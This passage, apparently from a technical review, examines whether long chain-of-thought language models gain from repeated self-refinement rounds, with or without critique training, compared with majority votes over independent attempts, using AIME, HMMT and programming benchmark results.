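Accuracy rose quickly on the hexagon and the circles and settled at a high level. It also settled quickly on the sequence and the disk, but most solutions were still wrong. On the pentagon it climbed slowly and was still rising after 80 rounds. The vote improved rapidly within the first ten rounds for most of the five problems, so the long chains mattered mainly for the pentagon.

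The pentagon result is possible even though the model failed all 128 single attempts, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail 128 times in a row more than a quarter of the time. Unlike independent attempts, the loop can build on such a small chance, since a chain that finds the right answer may keep it for many rounds. If each round had a 0.5% chance of repairing a wrong solution and the same chance of spoiling a right one, about 26% of chains would be right after 75 rounds, and the share would still be rising towards 50%.

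On the full AIME exams, the method raised pass@1 from 82.8% to 89.3% in 2024 and from 74.4% to 83.4% in 2025, or about two more problems on the first exam and nearly three on the second. Going by the table, the hard problems contributed only about 4.0 of the 6.5 points gained in 2024 and 2.4 of the 9.0 in 2025. The rest came from problems that voting could already solve but single attempts often got wrong. With a vote across chains, the small model also beat its much larger teacher's single-attempt accuracy, but a single chain fell slightly short of it.

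Liu and colleagues then ran the same nine problems with Huang and Yang's stopping rule from the previous section, under which several approvals or rejections in a row end the loop. With this rule, the method solved two problems instead of five. On the pentagon and one of the 2024 problems, chains stopped too early without a solution, and on another they accepted wrong solutions. With a weak judge on hard problems, continuing regardless of the verdicts worked better. Huang and Yang designed their rule for much stronger models, so this result doesn't count against it in general.

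### How the loop solved the pentagon problem

The problem is to find the smallest possible sum of the distances from a point X to the five corners of a convex pentagon ABCDE with AB = 14, BC = 7, CD = 24, DE = 13 and EA = 26, and with angles of 60° at B and E. This minimum has the form m + n√p, and the answer is m + n + p.

One way to solve it is to split the sum into two parts:

- BX + EX is at least the length of BE, which is 38, and equals 38 only when X lies on the segment BE.
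- AX + CX + DX is smallest at the Fermat point of triangle ACD, the point from which each side spans an angle of 120°. There it equals 19√3.

In this pentagon the Fermat point lies on BE, so a single point minimises both parts. The smallest sum is 38 + 19√3, about 70.91, and the answer is 38 + 19 + 3 = 60.

Liu and colleagues print two excerpts in which the model goes from a wrong answer to the right one. In both, the model first mistakenly puts X at the midpoint of BE, which gives 38 + 21√3, or about 74.37, and it answers 62.

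In the first excerpt, the critique correctly notes that the unit vectors from X to the corners don't cancel at the midpoint, as they would at a true minimum. It also gives the sum at (10, 10) as 70.07, which is impossible because no point has a sum below 70.91. The actual sum there is about 71.8, which is still lower than the midpoint's, so the midpoint is not the minimum. The new solution finds the Fermat point and the bound 38 + 19√3, but then falsely states that BX + EX can't equal 38 at that point. This contradicts its own conclusion, and it answers 60 anyway.

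The second excerpt starts from 62 again, so if both come from the same chain, the model returned to a wrong answer after finding the right one. The critique searches along BE numerically and finds a minimum of about 70.913, a third of the way from B to E. This is very close to the right value, but the critique claims that it can't be written as m + n√p. The next solution writes it as 38 + 19√3 and answers 60.

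Both critiques contain a false statement, and both led to the right answer. This is what supporters of repetition mean when they say critiques needn't be reliable. A critique only has to be likely enough to move the solution in the right direction. But a grader would still reject the first corrected solution as a proof.

### Do the gains hold up on other problems?

Sixty problems, only five of them newly solved, are a small basis for a general claim. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) best answer this objection in *Population-Evolve*. They reran Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning as a baseline for a competing method, so they had no stake in making it look good. They used 32 rounds and averaged 16 chains. They tested it on AIME 2025, 60 HMMT problems from 2024 and 2025, and 30 problems from BRUMO, a contest held at Brown University.

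| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 and 2025 | BRUMO 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 80.8% → 85.4% | 53.2% → 61.5% | 80.5% → 85.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 75.0% → 85.4% | 53.6% → 65.3% | 79.4% → 89.0% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 79.8% → 91.9% | 58.0% → 77.1% | 80.1% → 94.8% |

All nine scores rose, by between 4.6 and 19.1 points. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 10.4 points on AIME 2025, close to the 9.0 that Liu and colleagues found. With the longest traces allowed, this model's score had a standard deviation of 2.8 points from chain to chain. The average of 16 chains is therefore uncertain by only about 0.7 points, so chance in the sampling can't explain a ten-point gain.

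Larger open models have less room to improve. Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Recursive Thinking*, ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B for 64 rounds on AIME 2025. The model receives its previous solution and a short list of answers it has already rejected, and a vote over the rounds decides the final answer. Across six runs, three with each model, accuracy was 100% in four and 96.7% in two. A vote over 64 independent attempts had scored 96.7% for gpt-oss-120b and 93.3% for Qwen3-235B, so the difference is at most two problems. Zhuang and colleagues call the mathematics results preliminary.

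They also tried adding each previous answer to the prompt without building the list of rejected ones. With the full context available, accuracy levelled off at about 93%, which they attribute to the accumulated text diluting the reasoning. So for these models repetition alone was not enough, and the result depended on what each round passed to the next. The list of rejected answers is a form of memory that needs no training, but it is much more elaborate than "please re-answer".

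### Cost and dead ends

A few rounds of Multi-round Thinking take fairly little compute. QwQ-32B wrote about 40,500 tokens over its four attempts, three times as many as in the first attempt, and its score rose by 2.8 points. Nearly two-thirds of that gain came from the first repeat.

Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning uses far more tokens. Liu and colleagues estimate that solving the pentagon problem took about 10 million. This seems to refer to a single chain, since 80 rounds of two calls, each with a limit of 64,000 tokens, come to 10.2 million. If it covered all 64 chains, each call would average only about 1,000 tokens, far too few for this kind of model. The full vote could therefore have used as many as 650 million tokens on one school competition problem. The rounds also have to run one after another, so more hardware shortens the wait much less than it does for independent attempts.

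Supporters can reply that repetition uses tokens efficiently when the chain is short. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3-mini scored 81.5% on AIME 2024 with about 49,000 tokens when it refined its answer over several short rounds, compared with 76.9% when it used one long trace. Wu, Wang and colleagues report that the model's fifth attempt beat a ten-way vote with less than a third of the tokens. Neither result justifies an 80-round chain, though a user could reserve such chains for problems where the first few rounds produce no agreement.

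More rounds also don't help if the model keeps returning to the same wrong ideas. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) studied 27 combinations of methods, models and benchmarks and found that this often happens in sequential refinement. Switching between different models helped chains move past those ideas and reach solutions that independent attempts had missed. The study did not test frontier models.

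This fits the results on the four AIME problems that the 80-round chains failed to solve. On three of them, the share of correct solutions ended at or near zero, and on two of those three it was lower than in single attempts. The model apparently has almost no chance of repairing its solution on such problems, so neither more rounds nor a vote will help.

### A training experiment that did not help

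If repetition helps without training, training might make it help more. Tian and colleagues tested this with AM-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model they had trained earlier. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer difficult mathematics and programming tasks repeatedly until it reached a verified correct answer, and collected about 100,000 examples. They fine-tuned their model on these examples and had the fine-tuned version revise the original model's first attempts.

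On AIME 2024, the fine-tuned model scored 75.9% after one round, compared with 76.7% for the model without the extra training. Its average over the four tests was 73.5%, compared with 74.2%. The largest gap was in programming, where it scored 57.9%, compared with 60.2%, and fell slightly below the 58.3% scored on first attempts.

This is only weak support for plain repetition. Training on 100,000 examples added nothing to a one-line prompt, but the AIME difference is well within the noise, and this was a single preliminary trial. The choice of examples may also have hurt the trained model. Tian and colleagues wanted to teach it to correct earlier mistakes, but a model that mostly sees wrong earlier answers in training could learn to distrust right ones as well. They did not report the harm rate, which would have shown whether this happened.

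The procedure that produced the examples also never asks for a critique, so they showed the model only an old answer and then a better one. We can therefore learn little from the trial about training a model to find and explain its errors before it tries again.

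## The view that models must be trained to criticise themselves

Xu and colleagues think that long chain-of-thought models gain little from a second round because their training never taught them to judge a finished solution. These models learn by solving problems from scratch, which includes rechecking steps inside a trace. A model can be good at that without being able to read its own summary, decide whether it is right and explain what to change. If so, a fairly small amount of training on critiques should make a second round much more productive.

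### What the untrained models wrote

Xu and colleagues first tested two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on AIME 2024. They used the prompt described earlier, which asks for a critique and a verdict before any rewrite. The 7B model produced what they call informative critiques in 0% of cases, and the 32B model in 8.5%. Accuracy rose from 57.1% to 58.7% for the 7B model, a gain of about half a problem, and from 72.1% to 72.9% for the 32B model.

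Xu and colleagues counted a text as "informative" if it only tried to judge the earlier answer. (Their appendix defines the term the other way round, which is evidently a slip.) The 0% therefore shows that the 7B model never gave the requested verdict, but not that its verdicts would have been bad. Teaching a model to give a verdict is much easier than teaching it to give a correct one.

It is also unclear which prompt produced the scores after revision. The same two numbers, 58.7% and 72.9%, appear in the main results for a different baseline, an adaptation of Tian and colleagues' Multi-round Thinking. Xu and colleagues call that baseline "ThinkTwice", but it is unrelated to the 2026 training method of that name described below. On AIME 2025, the baseline lowered the 7B model's score from 43.7% to 42.9% and raised the 32B model's from 54.4% to 54.8%. Whichever prompt was used, a second try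 barely changed these two models' accuracy on AIME.

### Teaching critique with 1,730 examples

Xu and colleagues then built a training set and called the resulting models Double-Checker. They started with about 8,000 difficult problems whose answers a program can check. For two of the four source collections, they kept only problems that both the 7B and the 32B model got wrong at least twice in four tries. Each critique example was made as follows:

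1. A much stronger teacher model, either DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-235B-A22B, solves the problem, and a program compares its answer with the key.
2. The teacher reads the summary, learns whether the answer was right, and writes a critique. The prompt tells it not to give the solution and not to reveal that it knew the result.
3. If the answer was wrong, the teacher writes a new solution with the old summary and the critique in view. Xu and colleagues keep the example only if the new answer is right.
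4. If the answer was right, the example ends with the critique and a stock sentence confirming the old answer.

The abstract describes all 1,730 training examples as "self-critical", but about half seem to be ordinary solved problems. According to the appendix, 861 are ordinary, which leaves about 870 with a critique.

Training raises the probability of the teacher's text. For an ordinary example, that text is the trace and summary, conditioned on the question, P(T₀ ⊕ S₀ | Q). For a critique example, it is the critique, new trace and new summary, conditioned on the question and the old summary, P(C₁ ⊕ T₁ ⊕ S₁ | Q ⊕ S₀). The model therefore learns to critique and revise in a single output.

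Telling the teacher the result guarantees that every verdict in the training data is correct. The trained model isn't told the result for a new problem, so it has to learn from the examples what a wrong solution looks like. It could also learn something less useful, such as how often the verdict is "incorrect". Step 3 removes critiques that led to another wrong answer, but it can't show that the remaining critiques caused the corrections, because a strong teacher may have solved the problem on its second try without the critique's help.

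Every critique has three parts: an analysis of the summary, suggestions for improvement, and a verdict. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a problem from AIME 2024. Of the 900 residents of a town, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a spade, and all 900 own a bag of candy hearts. Of these residents, 437 own exactly two of these things and 234 own exactly three. How many residents own all four?

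If x residents own all four, then 900 − 437 − 234 − x = 229 − x own only the candy hearts. Counting possessions instead of people gives

195 + 367 + 562 + 900 = (229 − x) + 2 × 437 + 3 × 234 + 4x,

or 2,024 = 1,805 + 3x, so x = 73.

According to the printed critique, the first solution is "Incorrect" and combined the "exactly two" and "exactly three" groups directly without accounting for overlaps. The critique suggests re-examining the definitions, using inclusion–exclusion, and setting up equations from the known totals. It does not clearly identify which step failed, but the last suggestion leads directly to the equation above. Double-Checker solved this problem, while the original 7B model repeated its wrong answer when asked for a critique.

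### Results on AIME

The trained models run the loop described at the start, which passes on only the latest summary and stops when the verdict is "correct". Xu and colleagues allowed up to three rounds for the 7B model and one for the 32B model. They also fine-tuned both models on the same problems without critiques, to see how much the extra problems and solutions contribute by themselves. The table gives pass@1 averaged over 16 runs:

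| Model | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AIME 2025 | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.7% | 43.7% | 72.1% | 54.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 57.1% | 43.3% | 74.6% | 60.4% |
| Double-Checker with its rounds | 66.4% | 48.1% | 79.8% | 68.6% |
| Gain over the original | +9.7 | +4.4 | +7.7 | +14.2 |
| Gain over plain fine-tuning | +9.3 | +4.8 | +5.2 | +8.2 |

The abstract of Xu and colleagues' paper gives the improvement in pass@1 on AIME as "from 4.4% to 18.2%". These figures are meant as the smallest and largest gains in percentage points, though they look like accuracies. The largest gain is also wrong, because the rise from 54.4% to 68.6% is 14.2 points. Misreading 54.4 as 50.4 would give 18.2.

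The comparison with plain fine-tuning matters more. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of at most about three points, so the gains of 4.8 and 5.2 points aren't conclusive individually. But all four gains are positive, and two are large. On the mathematics part of OlympiadBench, the advantage over plain fine-tuning is smaller, at 3.4 points for the 7B model and 2.2 for the 32B model.

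The gap is widest on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, where the 7B model scored 44.4% with Double-Checker and 24.2% with plain fine-tuning. The original 7B model scored 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of its runs probably never reached a readable answer, so part of the gain with Double-Checker may come from finishing more often.

### How much comes from training, and how much from the rounds

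Xu and colleagues report enough on AIME 2024 to separate the effect of training from that of the rounds:

| Model | Original, first attempt | Original, asked again | Trained, round 0 | Trained, round 1 | Trained, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.7% | 58.7% | 57.3% | 62.7% | about 66.5% |
| 32B | 72.1% | 72.9% | 77.7% | 79.8% | 79.6–79.8% |

For the 7B model, training added only 0.6 points to the first attempt, and the critique rounds added 9.2. For the 32B model, training added 5.6 points to the first attempt, and the critique rounds added 2.1, all in the first round.

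Training did make the rounds more useful to the 7B model. The first round added 5.4 points after training, compared with about two points for the original model. The same is true of the 32B model, though the difference is smaller, at 2.1 points against 0.8. This is the best evidence for Xu and colleagues' view, but they did not run the original models, or the ones with plain fine-tuning, for three rounds. Earlier results with other small models suggest that both would have gained something too.

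Plain fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the 32B model's first attempt from 72.1% to 74.6%, so the problems and solutions in the training data account for perhaps 2.5 of the 5.6 points gained with critique training. The other 3.1 points may mean that practice in criticising finished solutions also improves the checking a model does inside its trace, but a difference of that size could be noise.

The 32B model's flat curve after round 1 has at least two possible explanations. In a loop with a stopping rule, a solution never changes once the model approves it, so accuracy levels off when the model has approved nearly every solution, right or wrong. Accuracy can also level off because repairs and harms cancel out. Xu and colleagues report neither approval rates nor repair and harm rates, so we can't tell these two explanations apart.

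The models are hard to compare by size because their limits on rounds differ. Each limit is the round at which that model scored best on AIME 2024, and Xu and colleagues do not explain how they chose the limits. If they chose them after seeing the test scores, the reported results are slightly too high. The effect on the 32B model's AIME 2024 score would be at most 0.2 points, because its score barely changed in later rounds.

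The training mixture also mattered. When Xu and colleagues trained the 7B model only on critique examples, without the ordinary solved problems, it scored 57.5% on AIME 2024 after its rounds of critique. That was about nine points below the full version and hardly better than the original model. They suspect it lost some ability to solve problems directly, though they give no first-attempt score for this variant. Leaving out the examples written by Qwen3 lowered the score to 62.0%. Adding fewer than 400 examples in which the teacher needed two rounds to reach the right answer made almost no difference on AIME 2024 (66.7%) and slightly lowered the score on AIME 2025, from 48.1% to 46.7%.

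### What the extra rounds cost

Each later round takes much less compute than the first attempt. On AIME 2024, the 7B model wrote an average of 13,500 tokens in its first attempt, then 4,600, 3,600 and 3,100 in the next three rounds. The total is about 24,900 tokens, 1.8 times as many as in the first attempt alone.

For that price, a user couldn't even afford two independent attempts, and two attempts are no use for a majority vote. They either agree or tie. If each is right with probability p and a coin toss settles ties, the chance of a right final answer is

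p² + 2p(1 − p) × ½ = p,

the same as for one attempt. A vote can help only from the third attempt, which would bring the total to about 40,500 tokens. Within this small budget, a gain of nine points is impressive.

The later rounds are probably short because many of them contain only a critique and an approval. A round with a full rewrite would use many more tokens than the average round, so the total could be well above 24,900 tokens for hard problems, which are also where the most correction is needed.

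### Rewarding the second answer instead of the critique

Double-Checker needs a teacher much stronger than the model it trains, and the best models have no such teacher. Jiao, Wen and colleagues (2026) make this point in *ThinkTwice* and instead use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the more successful tries more likely. Their method needs only problems with known answers.

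Each pair of training steps works like this:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the model accordingly.
2. The method picks one of the eight at random and shows it to the updated model, with an instruction to check every calculation, point out any mistakes, and give a refined solution. The instruction is the same whether the solution is right or wrong.
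3. The model writes eight refined solutions, which earn the same reward for a right final answer, and training adjusts the model again.

The strength of each adjustment depends on how a solution compares with the other seven:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a right solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. A second phase helps because when every first attempt at a problem fails, the refinements may still be a mixture of right and wrong.

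This scheme rewards the model for a correct new answer, regardless of the quality of its critique of the old solution. It also rewards the model for leaving a correct answer alone, which plain training on corrected mistakes does not teach.

Jiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B on 7,500 problems and tested them on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. The comparison method, GRPO, uses the same kind of reward but trains only on first attempts. These scores are pass@4, the chance that at least one of four runs is right:

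| Model and training | Before refinement | After one round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 29.2% | 45.3% | +16.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 39.1% | 48.9% | +9.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, ThinkTwice | 44.1% | 60.4% | +16.3 |
| OLMo3-7B, untrained | 32.8% | 39.3% | +6.5 |
| OLMo3-7B, GRPO | 39.4% | 46.0% | +6.7 |
| OLMo3-7B, ThinkTwice | 39.2% | 49.3% | +10.1 |

The abstract's headline gain of 11.5 points is the difference between two trained versions of Qwen3-4B after one round of refinement, ThinkTwice at 60.4% and the other at 48.9%. It is not the improvement from refinement itself. ThinkTwice was already 5 points ahead before refinement, so the round widened its lead by 6.5 points.

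The untrained Qwen3-4B gained almost exactly as much from a round of refinement as the ThinkTwice version did. Training raised this model's scores before and after refinement by about 15 points each. OLMo3-7B better fits the view that refinement must be learned, since a round added 6.5 points without ThinkTwice training and 10.1 with it. But a second round took the untrained OLMo3-7B to 47.3%, only two points below the ThinkTwice version after one round.

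Jiao and colleagues also used versions of the models that answer without a long chain of thought, and they cut off first attempts at 3,000 tokens. Some of the large gains from refinement probably come from giving the model a second chance to finish. In one of their examples, a geometry problem about an octagon, the first attempt had the right plan but ended without an answer, and the refinement completed it. A model with a 32,000-token limit would need that second chance less.

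The change in harm rate is more relevant to long chain-of-thought models. On the training problems, ThinkTwice's harm rate fell nearly to zero in the second half of training, while the GRPO model's stayed more than five times as high as that of ThinkTwice's best version. ThinkTwice also had the higher repair rate throughout. A lower harm rate raises the accuracy that repeated rounds can reach, and it matters most for models that already get most problems right. Tian and colleagues' unsuccessful fine-tuning trial had no comparable reward for preserving right answers.

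In another test, Jiao and colleagues had each model refine solutions written by the others. The ThinkTwice model gave the best results whoever had written the first solution. This could mean that it revises better, but it could also mean that it solves problems better and mostly works them out again, as it also had the best average first-attempt score. Training with ThinkTwice for 300 steps took only 3% longer than with GRPO, and it reached its best version sooner, after 7.2 hours instead of 8.6.

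### From programming to mathematics

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, trained two 4-billion-parameter long chain-of-thought models, Qwen3-4B and its successor Qwen3-4B-2507, to refine computer programs. Programming contests show entrants a few test cases but judge programs on hidden ones, so a program that passes the visible tests can easily be wrong. Their loop therefore prompts the model to recheck its program even after it passes, and stops only after eight passes in a row or 16 attempts.

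The training set combined 4,500 programming problems with about 4,200 of each model's own attempts, which the model had to revise. Few of these attempts were correct; for Qwen3-4B, 309 of 4,260 were (7%). Training on mostly wrong attempts teaches the model to doubt the solution it is given. That is useful when passing the visible tests is weak evidence that a program is correct, but it gives the model little practice in leaving a correct solution unchanged.

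On AIME there are no tests to run, so each round shows the model its last solution and asks it to check the steps, then either confirm the answer or find a better one. The results, averaged over 16 runs, were:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, first attempt | 72.7% | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| After RefineRL, first attempt | 71.7% | 65.2% | 64.8% |
| After RefineRL, up to 16 rounds | 79.0% | 72.9% | 72.1% |

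Training on programs left the average first-attempt score unchanged at 67.2%. The rounds then raised the average to 74.7%. For Qwen3-4B-2507, training alone raised the average from 80.3% to 82.5%.

Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that the habit of refinement carries over from programming to mathematics. But the results can't support that conclusion without a comparison to the untrained models' gains from the same rounds on AIME, which they don't report. The comparison matters because, on one set of LiveCodeBench programming problems, the loop alone raised the untrained Qwen3-4B from 52.5% to 62.1%, and training raised it only slightly more, to 64.1%.

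Wu, Wang and colleagues come close to making the missing comparison. In their ten-round test, where the model could see its full previous solution, the untrained Qwen3-4B reached 76.7% on both AIME 2025 and AIME 2026, about four points higher than the RefineRL version on each. The comparison is rough because the sampling settings and length limits differed and each gap amounts to little more than one problem. Still, it gives no reason to think that training on programs was needed.

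### Training and rounds measured separately

Wu, Wang and colleagues also trained their models, and they report results for all four combinations of training and rounds. Their method uses neither an answer key nor critiques. The model writes a solution, then writes a second one given the first. It then starts a fresh attempt, and a frozen copy of the original model, given one of the earlier solutions, predicts each next token of that attempt. Training moves the model's predictions towards the copy's.

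When the model answers from the question alone, the copy can see the first solution, so the model learns to answer as if it had already tried once. When the model refines the first solution, the copy can see the second, so the model learns to refine as if it had already done another round.

These are the average scores on five contests:

| Model | Untrained, first attempt | Untrained, ten rounds | Trained, first attempt | Trained, ten rounds |
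|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.8% | 39.7% | 42.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.8% | 64.3% | 61.9% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.1% | 66.3% | 64.2% | 72.2% |

Without training, ten rounds of refinement added 4.9 points for the smallest model, 8.6 for the middle one and 6.2 for the largest. After training, they added 8.5, 7.7 and 8.1. Training clearly made the rounds more productive for the smallest model and perhaps for the largest, but not for the middle one. The gains from training and refinement mostly add together. These results count against the strong claim that refinement fails until a model has learned to critique, but they support the weaker claim that training is useful.

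A test of prompts gives Xu and colleagues some support. When Wu, Wang and colleagues told the untrained 4B model to check and correct its previous solution, it scored 60.4% on the two 2026 contests, compared with 63.6% when they showed it the solution neutrally. Both scores were much better than that of a single attempt. The instruction lowered the harm rate from 2.0% to 1.2%, but it lowered the repair rate more, from 3.8% to 2.1%.

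One HMMT problem shows what training can change. Someone repeatedly picks one piece of a stick at random, with every piece equally likely, and breaks it in half. What is the expected length, after five breaks, of the piece that contains the stick's red end? After n breaks there are n + 1 pieces, so the red piece is chosen with probability 1 / (n + 1) and then loses half its length. On average, its length is multiplied by (2n + 1) / (2n + 2), and five breaks give

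1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 7/8 × 9/10 = 63/256.

The untrained model was still answering 1/10 after nine rounds and found the right answer in the tenth. The trained model began with a formula that made longer pieces more likely to be picked, but in its first round it counted the pieces and corrected the formula, and it kept the right answer from then on. Wu, Wang and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their method, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

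The training also had an unusual advantage because it used the same contest questions as the test, though without their answers. When Wu, Wang and colleagues trained the 4B model on AIME 2026 and tested it on three other contests, its first-attempt score rose by 2.4 points on average. Training on HMMT 2026 raised the score by 3.1 points on another three. Training on the tested contests had raised it by a little over six points, so at least half of that gain came from training on the test questions.

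For AIME 2026, that practice took 100 updates of about 950,000 tokens each, or more than three million tokens for each of the 30 problems. At 15,000 tokens per attempt, the same number of tokens would allow about 200 independent attempts at every problem. In a vote over just 64 attempts, the trained and untrained models both scored 80%.

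## The view that independent attempts use the compute better

A third group of researchers would have replaced that training with 200 independent attempts. They expect a majority vote over those attempts to be more reliable than asking the model which of its answers is right.

### The case against self-correction in 2023

This argument is older than long chain-of-thought models. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct itself doesn't give the right answer at the start. They noticed that some earlier studies had stopped the self-correction loop once an answer matched the answer key, so a right answer could never turn wrong.

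They ran the loop with and without the key. In each round, the model reviewed its answer for problems and then answered again. These are the results on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test:

| Model | First attempt | With the key, up to two rounds | Without it, one round | Without it, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
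| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | – | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% | – | 43.5% | 36.5% |

With the answer key, GPT-3.5 corrected about a third of its wrong answers. Without it, the model changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues concluded that models of the time could not judge their own reasoning. They also tried three review prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, including one that told the model its answer might be right or wrong. Every prompt lowered both models' accuracy, although with the best one GPT-4-Turbo answered only one fewer question correctly out of 200.

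They also tested debate, in which several copies of a model read each other's answers and respond. GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with a single attempt. With six responses, debate scored 83.2% and a majority vote 85.3%. With nine, debate scored 83.0% and the vote 88.2%. An earlier study had compared debate among three copies with a vote over three responses, without counting the extra responses that debate required.

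These scores are a poor guide to long chain-of-thought models. None of the four models was trained to reason at length, and GPT-4 already solved nearly all the problems, so revision could correct few of its answers and spoil many. The lasting contribution of Huang and colleagues is the requirement that any self-correction method beat a majority vote over independent attempts using the same amount of compute.

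### The same comparison with long reasoning models

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, repeated the comparison with models that do reason at length. They finished the experiments before September 2025, with models from that year: two sizes each of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

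For parallel sampling, they generated 64 independent solutions to each AIME 2025 problem and took majority votes within subsets of various sizes. For sequential refinement, they ran chains of eight solutions, repeated each chain eight times, and scored the latest answer. The model saw only its previous solution in one version and all its previous solutions in the other.

At the same number of solutions, the vote was more accurate than the chain, most clearly for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Showing the model only its last solution worked slightly better than showing it the whole history.

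Gu and colleagues also compared two prompts. One was Tian and colleagues' "please re-answer", and the other told the model to find problems with its previous response and improve the answer. Tian's prompt did better on AIME. With the fault-finding prompt, accuracy didn't rise reliably as the chain grew, and in some Qwen3 runs it fell. Telling a model to find problems implies that there are some, which may lead it to abandon right answers, but Gu and colleagues don't report repair and harm rates. On programming problems, the two prompts performed about equally.

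A chain should be able to do everything independent attempts can, since the model can ignore what it wrote before. Gu and colleagues therefore tested three explanations for the chain's lower accuracy.

Parallel sampling chooses its answer by vote, while a chain normally returns its last answer. Taking a vote over the solutions in each chain as well, to remove this difference, made the accuracy curve smoother but no higher. With only a few solutions, the vote sometimes lowered accuracy.

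They then replaced the vote with a perfect verifier, which picks a correct solution whenever there is one. The gap remained or widened, which means that eight linked solutions are less likely to include a correct one than eight independent solutions. This test is more informative than the vote because it removes any difference in how well the two methods select an answer.

Including old solutions makes the prompt longer, and long prompts can make models less accurate. But prompt length doesn't seem to fully explain the result, because a chain that shows only the last solution adds just 1,000 to 2,000 tokens or so, and it still did worse than independent attempts.

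Gu and colleagues also put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant computer code in front of programming problems and had Gemini 2.5 Flash solve them. Its accuracy was 62.2% without the extra text and between 61.2% and 63.2% with it. The share of problems with at least one correct program among eight showed no trend either. Length alone evidently did not lower accuracy, at least for this model on programming problems.

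**Lack of exploration.** The remaining explanation is that a model that sees an old solution tends to stay close to it. Consistent with this, the models wrote shorter traces when the prompt included earlier solutions. On programming problems with a long history in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces averaged under 2,000 tokens, even though it had no limit on its reasoning.

Qwen3-14B provides an example from AIME 2025. The problem is to count the ordered triples of positive integers up to 3⁶ whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷, and to give the last three digits of the count. The model's seventh solution assumes that sums of three cubes are spread evenly over all remainders. This gives 3¹⁸ / 3⁷ = 3¹¹ = 177,147 triples and the answer 147. Its eighth solution repeats the argument almost word for word and gives 147 again.

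The assumption that the sums are evenly spread is wrong, because a cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9. The true count is 5 × 3¹¹ = 885,735, so the answer is 735. A model that checked its own argument for flaws could have found this one by trying a few small cases.

To measure such copying more generally, Gu and colleagues converted each solution into a vector that represents its meaning and compared the vectors. For Qwen3-14B, the average similarity was 0.921 between independent solutions, 0.950 in chains where the model saw only its previous solution, and 0.962 in chains where it saw all its earlier ones. Solutions in chains were more alike than independent ones for every model tested. However, solutions also become more alike when a chain settles on the right answer, so greater similarity isn't necessarily a fault.

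Gu and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment. They ran chains of different lengths with Gemini 2.5 Flash on programming problems, then sampled several continuations in parallel from the end of each chain. The accuracy of a single continuation was higher after a longer chain. But when they used a perfect verifier to choose among many continuations, starting from scratch was best, and extra continuations of a long chain added little. So earlier solutions improved the average attempt but made the attempts less varied.

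Gu and colleagues also looked for a mechanism inside Qwen3-14B. *Attention heads* are parts of the network that control which earlier tokens influence the next one. Some of them, called *induction heads*, find an earlier passage that resembles the current one and make the model more likely to repeat what came next. In the plotted examples, such heads linked the new solution to each of the old ones, whether the old ones were right, wrong or mixed. This shows how copying could happen, but not how much it reduces accuracy. Measuring that would require disabling the heads and checking whether the solutions became more varied and more often right.

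Better feedback can overcome the tendency to copy. When the model received the errors from every test its program failed, including the hidden tests, chains matched parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but not for the 7-billion-parameter one. No contestant would have that information, and for a mathematics problem the only equivalent would be feedback from an expert reader.

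### Comparisons that count tokens

Gu and colleagues gave both methods the same number of solutions. Supporters of refinement can object that later solutions in a chain are shorter and so use less compute. Madaan and colleagues address this by counting tokens in two ways. The *total budget* is every token the model reads or writes, including drafts it later discards. The *sequential budget* includes only the tokens on the path to the final answer, so it roughly measures waiting time.

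They compared sequential refinement with a method they call Parallel-Distill-Refine:

1. The model writes several drafts independently.
2. It condenses them into a short text, either by summarising them all or by selecting the most promising ones.
3. It writes a new set of drafts with that text in view, and the cycle repeats. The last round produces a single answer.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash on AIME 2024, 17 rounds of sequential refinement scored 90.4% and used 442,000 tokens. Parallel-Distill-Refine scored 90.6% with the same total, but it would take much less time because its drafts are written in parallel, which makes the path to the final answer only 172,000 tokens long. Across smaller and larger settings, sequential refinement was the most accurate for a given number of tokens, since it discards no drafts.

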